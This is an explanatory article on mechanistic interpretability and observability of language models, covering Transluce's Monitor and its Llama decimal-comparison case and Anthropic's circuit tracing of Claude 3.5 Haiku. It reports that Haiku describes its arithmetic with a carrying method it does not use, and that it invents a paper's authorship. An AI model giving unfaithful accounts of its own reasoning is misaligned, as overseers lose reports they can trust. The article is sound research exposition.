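# Why It Matters to See How a Generative Model Reaches Its Output: Performance, Debugging and New Uses

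## What it means to see how a generative model reached an output

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a large body of examples. The best-known kind is the large language model, used in chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which takes a piece of text (the prompt) and writes a continuation. Developers mostly judge such a model by its output, asking it a set of questions and counting the right answers. This count does not show how the model reached any of those answers. The field that tries to find out is called interpretability, and its branch that studies a model's internal calculations is called mechanistic interpretability.

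### From prompt to text

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a long list of numbers for each token. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

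Here hₗ is a token's list after layer l. The term aₗ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and fₗ comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's list separately. Each layer adds these two terms to the list from the previous layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's list by one more table of numbers to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose the prompt is "The capital city of France is" and there are only three candidates, with scores of 5 for "Paris", 2 for "located" and 1 for "Lyon". Softmax would give them probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next token.

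The fixed tables in this process are the weights. They come from training, which adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. Activations are the values that internal units take for a particular input. Weights and activations together make up the model internals.

Anyone who has the weights can print all of these numbers. For a 100-token prompt, an 80-layer model that carries 8,192 numbers per token produces about 65 million of them, counting only the lists that pass between layers. Interpreting them is a bigger problem than their quantity. No programmer wrote code about capital cities, so there is no line to look up. Rai and colleagues compare the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, lists as one obstacle that a single neuron often encodes several unrelated concepts (researchers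 call this superposition), so a high value could mean several things.

Even a direct reading can mislead. The logit lens takes a token's list of numbers from an intermediate layer, treats it as if it came from the last layer, and shows which words score highest. Rai and colleagues report that in more than half of the earlier layers of the language model BLOOM, the top word was often just the input token. Later researchers suspected that early and late layers use different coordinates, so they trained a step to translate between them.

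In some small cases, researchers can explain well why a model produced a particular token. For example, a toy model given the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" continues with "urs", the next piece of the name. Researchers traced this to two attention components. One records that "urs" followed "D" the first time. When "D" appears again, the other reads that record and raises the score of "urs". This kind of pathway is called a circuit. Researchers have no comparable explanation for most outputs from most models.

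### Observability

Control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft and run chemical plants, worked out a precise version of this problem long before language models existed. Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defines a system's state as the smallest set of numbers needed to predict its future behaviour, and its outputs as the quantities that can be measured directly, such as a car's speed. A system is completely observable if measuring its outputs over a finite time is enough to determine its whole state. IEEE's reference page *Observability* equivalently requires that any two different starting states produce outputs an observer can tell apart.

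For example, suppose two leaking water tanks share a gauge that shows only their combined volume. Tank A keeps 90 per cent of its water each hour and tank B keeps 50 per cent. The gauge reads 10 litres and, an hour later, 7 litres. The equations A + B = 10 and 0.9A + 0.5B = 7 have one solution, 5 litres in each tank, so two readings are enough to work out how much each tank held. If both tanks instead keep 90 per cent, the second reading is 9 litres whatever the split, and no number of further readings will reveal it. Gilbert (1963) stated more generally that a system that is not observable has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from the available outputs.

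In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) took up the reverse question of which system produced a given record of inputs and outputs. For a linear system, the record determines only the part that can be both observed and controlled from outside, and very many systems may fit the same record. In some systems whose rules vary over time, the record does not even determine whether the system is stable. Kalman wrote that nothing was known about nonlinear systems. A language model is nonlinear, so these results apply to it only by analogy.

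Software engineers later borrowed the word. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, describes observability as understanding a system from the outside by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. This requires programmers to write the application so that it emits signals as it runs. Phillip Carter, a product manager at the software company Honeycomb, told the podcast SE Radio that he finds the control-theory definition less helpful than asking where a problem is occurring and, as far as one can tell, why. He thought language models were a natural fit for observability because users can type anything into a text box, and developers cannot test every possible input and usually cannot change the model.

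For generative models, observability is the degree to which one can tell how a model reached a given output from what one can record of the model or the system around it. Kalman's complete observability was instead a yes-or-no property. Kalman's engineer also has to infer a state that cannot be measured, whereas a language model's developer has all of the model's numbers on disk but lacks a way to interpret them. A customer who uses the same model over the internet, like the engineer, has to infer its state, with little more than prompts and answers to go on.

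### Logs, written reasoning and internals

People who want to explain an output use three kinds of record, and much confusion comes from looking in one kind for information that only another contains.

A log records the model's input and output and what the surrounding software did. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification still marked as in development, lists the fields: the model the application requested, the model that responded, the settings for random sampling, the number of tokens, and the messages. Recording the messages is optional because they are likely to contain personal data. In the specification's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model requests a call to a weather tool, the tool returns rain and 57°F, and the model writes a reply. If the model had replied that it was sunny, a developer could see from the log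 whether the tool had returned a wrong value or the model had misreported a correct one. Carter made a similar point to SE Radio: an application may make ten decisions about what background material to fetch before it calls the model, and after one bad decision, even the best response the model can produce may be based on bad information. A log can show which step went wrong, but if that step is the model's own calculation, the log doesn't show what happened inside it.

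Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader can follow the written argument and find a false premise or an arithmetic error in it. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the steps can shape the answer, but the text need not mention everything that influenced it. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. Experiments are needed to find out how often written reasoning is faithful. This question comes up again in the case of the long agent task.

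To find which internal calculation led to a given token, researchers need to examine the model's internals, which requires its weights. The companies behind the leading closed models do not release theirs, so outsiders work on open-weight models, which anyone can download. As of 2026, Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for this work, offers tools for models from Google, Alibaba, Meta and others, including a search over more than 50 million internal directions and units.

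### The tools for reading internals

The basic element of explanation is the feature, a direction or unit inside a model that responds to a recognisable concept. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a model given the token "dog" may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" in its activations. The "pet" feature would presumably also respond to "hamster".

Because single neurons mix concepts, researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training usually minimises both the error in rebuilding the original activations and the total strength of the entries used. The penalty on strength keeps most entries at zero. If one neuron is active on both contracts and recipes, an SAE might give contracts one dictionary entry and cooking another, so that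 a researcher can label each separately. The labels are still human guesses based on the texts that activate each entry, and the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly.

Researchers can test whether an internal value matters for an output by changing it, which is called an intervention. For example, a model given "The capital city of France is" answers "Paris". The researcher then runs the prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its activation from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer shifts towards "Rome", the answer depends on information about the country that this component carries. The opposite experiment copies one French activation into the Italian prompt to see whether that alone restores "Paris". A component is necessary if changing it breaks the answer, and to some degree sufficient if copying it in restores the answer. Setting a value to zero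 is simpler but riskier, because the model may never have met such a state in training and may fail from the disturbance rather than the missing information. Copying from a comparable prompt reduces that risk.

Intervening on each component separately takes many runs. Attribution instead estimates how much each input, neuron or feature contributed. One method, attribution patching, needs only two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates how steeply the output changes with each internal value, and the method multiplies that slope by the size of the proposed change. If a swap would lower a unit from 3 to 1, and the score of "Paris" rises by 0.4 for every point on that unit, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.8. A researcher can rank thousands of units this way and then intervene on the top ten to check the estimates, which assume a linear relationship that may not hold.

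A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property of what the model is processing. For example, they might collect activations while a model reads 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones, then train the probe to separate the two sets. If the probe also correctly sorts new statements, a developer could run it alongside the model to flag false ones. A working probe shows that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

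*Unboxing the Black Box* names the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness as a central weakness of these methods, along with the danger that an explanation reflects the researcher's own expectations. The survey also describes the methods as largely confined to small or simplified models. That is only partly right for SAEs, since Neuronpedia lists one for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has about 70 billion weights. But a dictionary of a large model's features falls far short of explaining how the model reaches its answers.

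### Two models with the same score

Two models can get the same test score by different methods. Suppose a shop owes a refund when a customer returns an item within 30 days. It tests two language models on 1,000 customer letters, 500 of which make a valid claim. Each model reads a letter and writes a reply that grants or refuses the refund. Model A compares the dates, gets 50 letters with muddled dates wrong, and scores 95 per cent. Model B grants a refund whenever the letter contains the word "receipt". That word appears in 475 of the 500 letters with valid claims and only 25 of the 500 others, so Model B also scores 95 per cent.

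Then the shop replaces letters with a web form, which prints "Please attach your receipt" at the top of every message. With the same mix of claims, Model A still scores 95 per cent. Model B grants every claim, so its score drops to 50 per cent.

The shop could not have discovered the problem from the score on the old test. The written reasoning might not have helped either, if both models wrote that the item came back in time. An intervention on a feature for "receipt" would have shown that Model B relied on the word, but so would simpler methods. All 50 of its errors are on letters where the word and the dates point to opposite answers, and a patient reader of the logs could have noticed this. Deleting the word from 20 letters and running them again would have revealed the problem in minutes. The analogy with Kalman's indistinguishable systems is limited because his systems match on every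 input, while the two models match only on the inputs that somebody tried. In principle, more tests can always separate the models, but somebody who has no reason to suspect the word "receipt" will not think of deleting it.

Two claims follow, and the cases test them. The first is that a fault is cheaper to repair when its cause is known. A shop that sees only the fall to 50 per cent may collect thousands of new messages and retrain, without learning whether the new version uses the dates or another shortcut. A shop that knows the model relies on the word "receipt" can remove the printed line from the form the same day, then train on messages where the word and the dates point to different answers. The claim fails where a remedy that ignores the cause, such as a reworded prompt or ordinary retraining, works as well for the same money. Each repair therefore needs to be compared with a simpler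 method, or baseline, starting with the case of a Llama model that ranked 9.11 above 9.8.

The other claim is that knowing the cause tells a deployer whether a test result will carry over to a new use. If the shop knows that Model A relies on dates, it can expect the score to hold up with the web form and worry instead about customers who write the day and month in a different order. The alternative is the simplest kind of application-specific validation, a fresh test on data from the new use. This test needs data that may not exist before launch or, in medicine, outcomes that may take years to appear. Where the data exist, the test may well answer the question without anyone looking inside the model.

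## Why Llama said 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In 2024, language models often said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, as Steinhardt noted in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit research lab that used this error in October 2024 to demonstrate Monitor, a tool for viewing and changing a language model's neurons. The demonstration used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes each step, from the wrong answer to a suspected cause, a repair and a test with a control, so a reader can check them.

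### Describing 458,752 neurons

A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward network. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, 458,752 in all. Monitor needs a short description of every one. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had other language models write these descriptions. They ran many chats and web pages through Llama and kept the excerpts on which each neuron was most active. For each neuron, a model called the explainer read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the strongest tokens highlighted, and proposed 25 descriptions.

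To pick the best description, another model (the simulator) read one description at a time and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of new excerpts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a perfect description scores 1. For one neuron near the end of the network, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one about "word fragments" such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron seems to respond to spelling, but somebody who had seen it respond only to "stable" could easily have guessed that it responds to meaning.

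On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged a correlation of 0.61 and those of a human expert 0.55. The simulator had trained on descriptions much like the explainer's, which may have helped the automatic ones, but they also scored slightly higher with a simulator that lacked this training, at 0.38 to 0.34. These scores are modest, since a correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity. Most of the test excerpts also activated the neuron strongly, whereas Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a large influence on an answer were sometimes active at lower levels, where the description might not apply.

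### From activation to a suspected cause

Monitor can sort neurons by activation or by attribution. A high activation suggests that the concept in the description is present somewhere in the model's processing of the text. Attribution estimates how far the neuron pushed the model towards one particular output token:

attribution = e × ∂z/∂e

Here e is the neuron's activation and z is the log probability the model gave the output token. The gradient ∂z/∂e is the rate at which z changes as e changes. The formula gives the same estimate as the attribution patching described earlier, with removing the neuron as the proposed change.

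Suppose Llama writes "11" after "9." and a user wants to know why. A neuron described as "numbers" has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.01, so its attribution is 0.04. Another, described as "Bible verses", has an activation of only 0.5 but a gradient of 0.6, so its attribution is 0.3. Sorting by attribution instead of activation therefore moves the Bible neuron above the numbers neuron. The formula predicts that setting the Bible neuron to zero would lower z by 0.3, which multiplies the probability of "11" by 0.74. A probability of 0.60 would drop to about 0.44.

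The prediction is accurate only to the extent that the gradient stays the same all the way down to zero. In a later Transluce paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) improved on this by freezing the curved parts of the calculation at the values they took on the given input, so that the backward pass works with straight lines. Their method outperformed an older one that averages the gradient over several steps, and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

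A list of several hundred neuron descriptions is still hard to read, so Monitor has an AI linter, named after the programs that flag suspicious lines of code. It groups the descriptions and highlights groups that seem out of place. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the suspicious groups concerned the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Both could plausibly explain the error, because a model that treated the numbers as dates or verses would put 9.11 higher. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

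A user can then test the explanation by typing a phrase such as "Bible verses". Monitor finds neurons whose descriptions match and turns them down or off. In the experiment, Meng and colleagues set 500 neurons to zero, about 0.1 per cent of the total.

### The test and what it leaves open

Meng and colleagues tested Llama on 1,280 comparisons. It got 55 per cent right before any change, little better than guessing. Removing random neurons left accuracy between 54 and 57 per cent. Removing the Bible-verse neurons raised it to 76 per cent, cutting errors from about 576 to about 307. When additional neurons were removed as well, accuracy was 79 per cent according to the write-up's table but 77 per cent according to its text. The lower figure would mean that the additional neurons contributed almost nothing, and even a rise from 76 to 79 per cent is close to what chance could produce in a sample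 of this size.

A gain of 21 percentage points is far too large to be chance, so these 500 neurons affect the answer. It's less clear that they do so because of their link to scripture. Meng and colleagues themselves suggest that the neurons may instead just add noise, and that removing any noisy activity might help.

The random control does little to rule this out, because most neurons probably have almost no influence on a given answer. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons nearly reproduced Llama's preference for "are" over "is" after words such as "The parents", with every other neuron held at its average. If comparing decimals depends on a similar number, a random 500 would include, on average, 0.2 of them. A better control would remove 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions but whose descriptions are unrelated to the Bible, dates or numbers. If accuracy still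 rose to 76 per cent, that would cast serious doubt on the biblical explanation.

The labels are another weakness. Choi and colleagues report "bible" neurons that are active on text with no biblical content, possibly because each neuron serves several concepts. Perhaps many of them respond to a pattern such as a number, a punctuation mark and another number, which appears in verses, dates, software versions and decimals. If so, removing them could help for a reason that has little to do with religion. SAE features have the same problem. Neuronpedia lists a feature in this Llama model that one automatic describer labelled "religious texts" and a second describer tied to chapter and verse markers such as "1:16". Only the second label would lead anyone to connect the feature with decimals. *NeuronScope* (2026) proposes sorting the texts that activate a neuron into groups and describing each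 group separately, instead of giving them all one label.

The linter also produced clusters that looked irrelevant, such as one about climbing. The American grading system for rock climbs puts 5.11 above 5.8, so even there it is easy to invent a connection, which is a reason for caution. If a researcher tries several clusters on a few questions and keeps the one that fixes them, the fix may work only for those questions. A reader of Transluce's founding letter described a fix of this kind. Llama gave zero as the number of r's in "berry", and Monitor showed clusters about currency and Indian cities (the rupee is often written "Rs"). With those neurons suppressed, Llama gave the correct answer, two. The result is intriguing, but it concerns one word and has no control. The 1,280 comparisons are much better evidence, although they cover only one kind of question.

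Setting neurons to zero may also change the answer just by disturbing the model, as described earlier. In their main tests, Arora and colleagues instead replaced each removed activation with its average over a dataset. Repeating Monitor's experiment with averages would show whether the gain depends on the method of removal. The arithmetic score also doesn't measure harm to other abilities. The same neurons presumably help Llama quote scripture, so a developer who wanted to keep the repair would have to test that too.

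### The same question in a different format

The error could also be explained without the Bible verses, by how language models represent numbers. Levy and Geva (2025) found that they do so digit by digit rather than by value. Such a model could go wrong just by comparing 11 with 8. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) starts from this finding and asks why the same Llama model fails on some prompts and succeeds on others.

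Sandoval asked the model the question in three formats. When the question was placed between "Q:" and "A:", the model answered wrongly every time. In Llama's official chat format, it answered wrongly in 95 per cent of runs according to one passage of the paper, and in all of them according to another. When the question was followed only by "Answer:", the model was always right.

Sandoval used the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last, to find where the formats diverge. At layer 25, the token "9" was much more likely in the working format, and Sandoval took this as the point where the model selects 9.8. But "9.11" also starts with "9", so the token's higher probability doesn't show which number the model was about to output.

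The intervention is more informative. Sandoval copied the attention output of layer 10 from the "Answer:" run into the "Q: A:" run, and the model switched to the right answer. Copying in the other direction made the model give the wrong answer in the "Answer:" format. The same experiment failed at layers 9 and 11, and copying whole layers produced gibberish. Taken at face value, these results mean that the prompt's format affects the comparison through attention about a third of the way through the network.

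There are good reasons to doubt some of these results. The model always picked its most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. A thousand runs would then amount to one observation, and it is hard to see how the chat format could fail in 95 per cent of them rather than all or none. An appendix also lists the "Q: A:" prompt as the one that works, which contradicts the main text.

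Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, units that run side by side. The paper claims that any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, while odd-numbered heads never help. Testing every combination 50 times, as the paper describes, would take about 6.6 million runs, yet it reports four to five hours of computing on one graphics processor. One figure also shows single even-numbered heads succeeding every time, although according to the text, seven or fewer always fail. The claim needs independent replication before anyone builds on it.

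Sandoval also tried five pairs of numbers. Llama got only two wrong in the "Q: A:" format, and the repair worked on 9.8 and 9.11 but not on 10.9 and 10.11. The paper nonetheless describes the repair as succeeding on 80 per cent of the pairs. In all five pairs, the number with fewer decimal places is also the larger one. A model that always picked the shorter number would therefore answer every pair correctly without comparing values, and a repair that only caused this preference would appear to work perfectly. Pairs such as 9.1 and 9.25, where the longer number is larger, would reveal the preference.

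Sandoval also used Monitor and found that most of the suspect neurons behaved almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong. One had an activation of 1.68 on the "9.11" tokens in the working format and 1.80 in the chat format. Shifting eight such neurons towards their values in the working format did not fix the error. This is only weak evidence against the Bible explanation, because Meng and colleagues switched off far more neurons, 500 in all, chosen by their descriptions. But it does suggest that the error isn't caused by just a few neurons.

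### Cheaper repairs and newer models

Changing the prompt looks like the simpler repair. In Sandoval's test, replacing "Q:" and "A:" with a single "Answer:" at the end gave the right answer for four of the five pairs and an unclear one for 10.9 and 10.11. The attention repair needs this format too, because it takes its activations from a run that has already answered correctly, and a developer could just use that answer.

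It is less certain whether the new prompt also beats Monitor's repair, because nobody seems to have tried it on the 1,280 comparisons, and five pairs are too few to compare with a score of 76 per cent. A simple test would be to run every comparison in both formats, with and without the 500 neurons, and count the errors. By Choi and colleagues' figures, writing descriptions for all of Llama's neurons cost about $21,000. That only had to be spent once, and the descriptions can be used for any other question about the model, but it is a lot to spend on this question alone.

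Neither repair is good enough for a product that has to compare decimals. The Bible-verse removal leaves about one answer in four wrong, whereas a line of ordinary code compares two decimals correctly every time. Monitor provided a hypothesis about the cause that few people would have thought of. That would have justified the effort of using it as a debugging tool if the hypothesis had led to a better repair than rewording the question, but so far the published results don't show that.

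The published error rates also cover only older models, so they do not show whether the leading models of 2026 still make the mistake. Sandoval lists six models, all from 2024 or earlier, and the error rates for their chat versions range from 5 per cent for Gemma-2B to 100 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are doubtful, because Sandoval describes ten runs per model, and ten runs cannot give an error rate of 5 or 95 per cent. If a newer model answered the original question correctly, that would not show that the problem is fixed, because the example became well known and is probably in the training text. A proper test would need new pairs of numbers in several prompt formats, and the number with more digits should be the larger one in half of the pairs.

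## Tracing single answers inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Monitor ranks neurons by how much each one contributed to an answer, but the ranking does not show how one neuron affects another. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published circuit tracing, a method that maps such connections for one answer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Two of its examples are directly relevant to debugging, a correct sum that Haiku explains wrongly and a false claim about who wrote a famous paper.

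### A stand-in for part of the model

Because single neurons often mix concepts, Ameisen and colleagues trace features instead. They get these features from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that they train to do the work of Haiku's feed-forward networks. Unlike an SAE, which rebuilds a layer's own activations, a transcoder takes the numbers that enter a feed-forward network and predicts the numbers that come out. "Cross-layer" means that a feature with its input at layer 5 can add to the output of layer 5 and of every layer after it. The predicted output of layer l is therefore a sum:

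ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here a₁ lists the activations of the features at layer 1, and the table D₁ₗ holds what those features contribute to layer l. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₗ and the true output, and a penalty keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token.

Replacing the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. They keep the attention pattern from Haiku's own run (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the numbers between layers. They also add an error term at every layer, equal to the difference between the true output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections guarantee that the model's output exactly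 matches Haiku's, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

### Building and testing the graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected version at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An arrow from node s to node t has the strength

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is how much each unit of that activation adds to the input of t. This is the same activation-times-slope calculation as Monitor's, applied to every pair of nodes. With attention and rescaling fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "say Austin" feature. It then adds 2 to that feature's input.

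Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so most of them have to go. The pruning algorithm ignores the arrows' signs and scales them so that those entering each node add up to 1. It then multiplies the strengths along each path. If half of the input to "Austin" comes from "say Austin", and "Texas" supplies 40 per cent of the input to "say Austin", that path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.2. Adding up the paths of every length gives a node's total influence:

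B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is the table of scaled strengths, and its powers cover paths of two steps, three steps and so on. Pruning removes nodes with little influence on the output. A graph's completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, and the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. After pruning, researchers label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

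The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They turned down a group of features, often to the negative of their original values, and observed how the other features and the answer changed. Turning down "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". That is good evidence for the graph, because it predicted this specific wrong answer.

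Other checks provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. They also held some layers fixed, which forces the direct effects there to agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in Haiku's answer as the most important evidence. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that graphs assigned to pairs of features with the effect of removing the earlier feature in each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs can help researchers choose which experiments to run, but the experiments are still necessary.

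### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku gets 36 + 59 right, and its graph contains several parallel paths. Some estimate the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another path deals only with the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The results combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

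The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the network needs such entries because of how features work. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. A feature that detected any sum equal to 5 would have to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input totals for these two sums, added together, equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers contribute to both pairs. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature also responds to a wrong sum. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations of numbers.

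Arithmetic also let the researchers check their labels thoroughly. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. They had made many mistakes when labelling features from ordinary text, such as taking a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. Most subjects don't allow such a complete check, which is another reason to be careful with labels such as Monitor's "Bible verses".

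The interventions mostly support the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit while keeping the tens. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Turning down the features for approximate size weakened the estimate but didn't affect the last-digit path. The paths therefore seem largely separate, though the graph doesn't predict every wrong answer.

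Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The description is plausible and partly right, since Haiku does combine 6 with 9, but it does not faithfully describe how Haiku got the answer. The researchers' explanation is that Haiku learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do arithmetic through a separate process.

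If a similar model answered 85, a developer who believed its written explanation would conclude that it had failed to carry, and might train it on more examples of carrying. The graph gives a reason to check the estimate of size instead. That might lead to a better repair, but this example can't show that, because Haiku's answer was correct.

The graph is more useful for predicting side effects. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, which is 1959 (the year before the journal began) plus 36. Replacing the feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. Someone who altered the feature to correct a sum would also need to check dates in bibliographies, which few people would think to do.

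### When a familiar name leads to a false answer

When a user asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name to the model, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, Haiku continues the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A model that learns to continue text learns to make plausible guesses, and later training as an assistant adds something that suppresses this one.

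The graph shows a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. For Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress them, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Haiku therefore declines unless something overrides that default. A standard graph shows only active features, so it would leave out a "can't answer" feature that another feature had switched off. Lindsey and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing the prompt about Jordan with one about an unfamiliar name. A developer investigating a false answer would likewise need a similar question that the model had declined.

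Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Many effects appeared only at strengths well above the features' normal activations. The mechanism probably exists, but other parts of the model must contribute to the decision.

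This default of declining to answer failed when Haiku was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. For Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the tracing work, Haiku declined to name a paper. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. As Lindsey and colleagues turned down the features active for Karpathy, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined. Apparently, recognising Karpathy's name was enough to override the default even though Haiku couldn't recall a paper, so it made the most plausible guess it could.

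A developer could use this diagnosis to choose training examples. The model needs examples of questions about famous people, some of which it can answer and some of which it can't. General training in caution might teach it to decline more questions about obscure people, which it already does. Permanently turning down the "known answer" features would be a poor fix, since turning them down on the Jordan question made Haiku hesitate over a fact it could recall.

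There is no evidence yet on whether the more targeted training would work better. Lindsey and colleagues didn't count invented papers across many names before and after the intervention, or compare the intervention with an instruction to admit uncertainty. Monitor's repair was at least tested on 1,280 comparisons. The intervention also only turns a false answer into a refusal, so a user who wants a paper by Karpathy still doesn't have one. A search tool could find one without anyone having to study Haiku's features.

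### How much of a model's work the graphs explain

These are two of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. Even for those prompts, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One reason is that the replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the two models' most likely next tokens matched when the replacement model ran without its corrections for each prompt. The best rate was 50 per cent, for a small research model with 18 layers. They tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, which excluded the easiest predictions. They give no matching rate for Haiku, but it may well be lower, because the transcoder's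 reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent for Haiku and about 11.5 per cent for the small model.

The error terms restore the exact output for a given prompt, but nobody can trace where their contributions came from, because arrows lead out of error nodes and never into them. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. This is a problem for debugging, because strange inputs often cause trouble.

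Another gap is that the graph uses the attention pattern from Haiku's run without explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it didn't show the more important step, how Haiku had picked out 1945.

A graph can also be complete and still wrong, if the replacement model reaches the same output by another route. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a LessWrong post, reports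 a test on a toy model whose workings were already known. The transcoder turned a multi-step calculation into a sum of single-step ones, and the usual penalty for active features encouraged this. A developer with such a graph might try to repair a direct connection that the model doesn't have.

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, with more time needed for validation. At one to two hours per graph, investigating 100 wrong answers would take a developer 100 to 200 hours. At a success rate of one in four, each useful explanation would take four to eight hours, not counting validation or transcoder training. That could be worthwhile for a serious, recurring fault, but it's far too slow for everyday complaints, where someone can try a new prompt in minutes.

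Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools such as probes may be enough once a researcher has a hypothesis. They argue for circuit tracing because thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. The Karpathy example supports this, although someone who had tried famous and obscure names might also have guessed the cause.

### Open tools and the Jacobian lens

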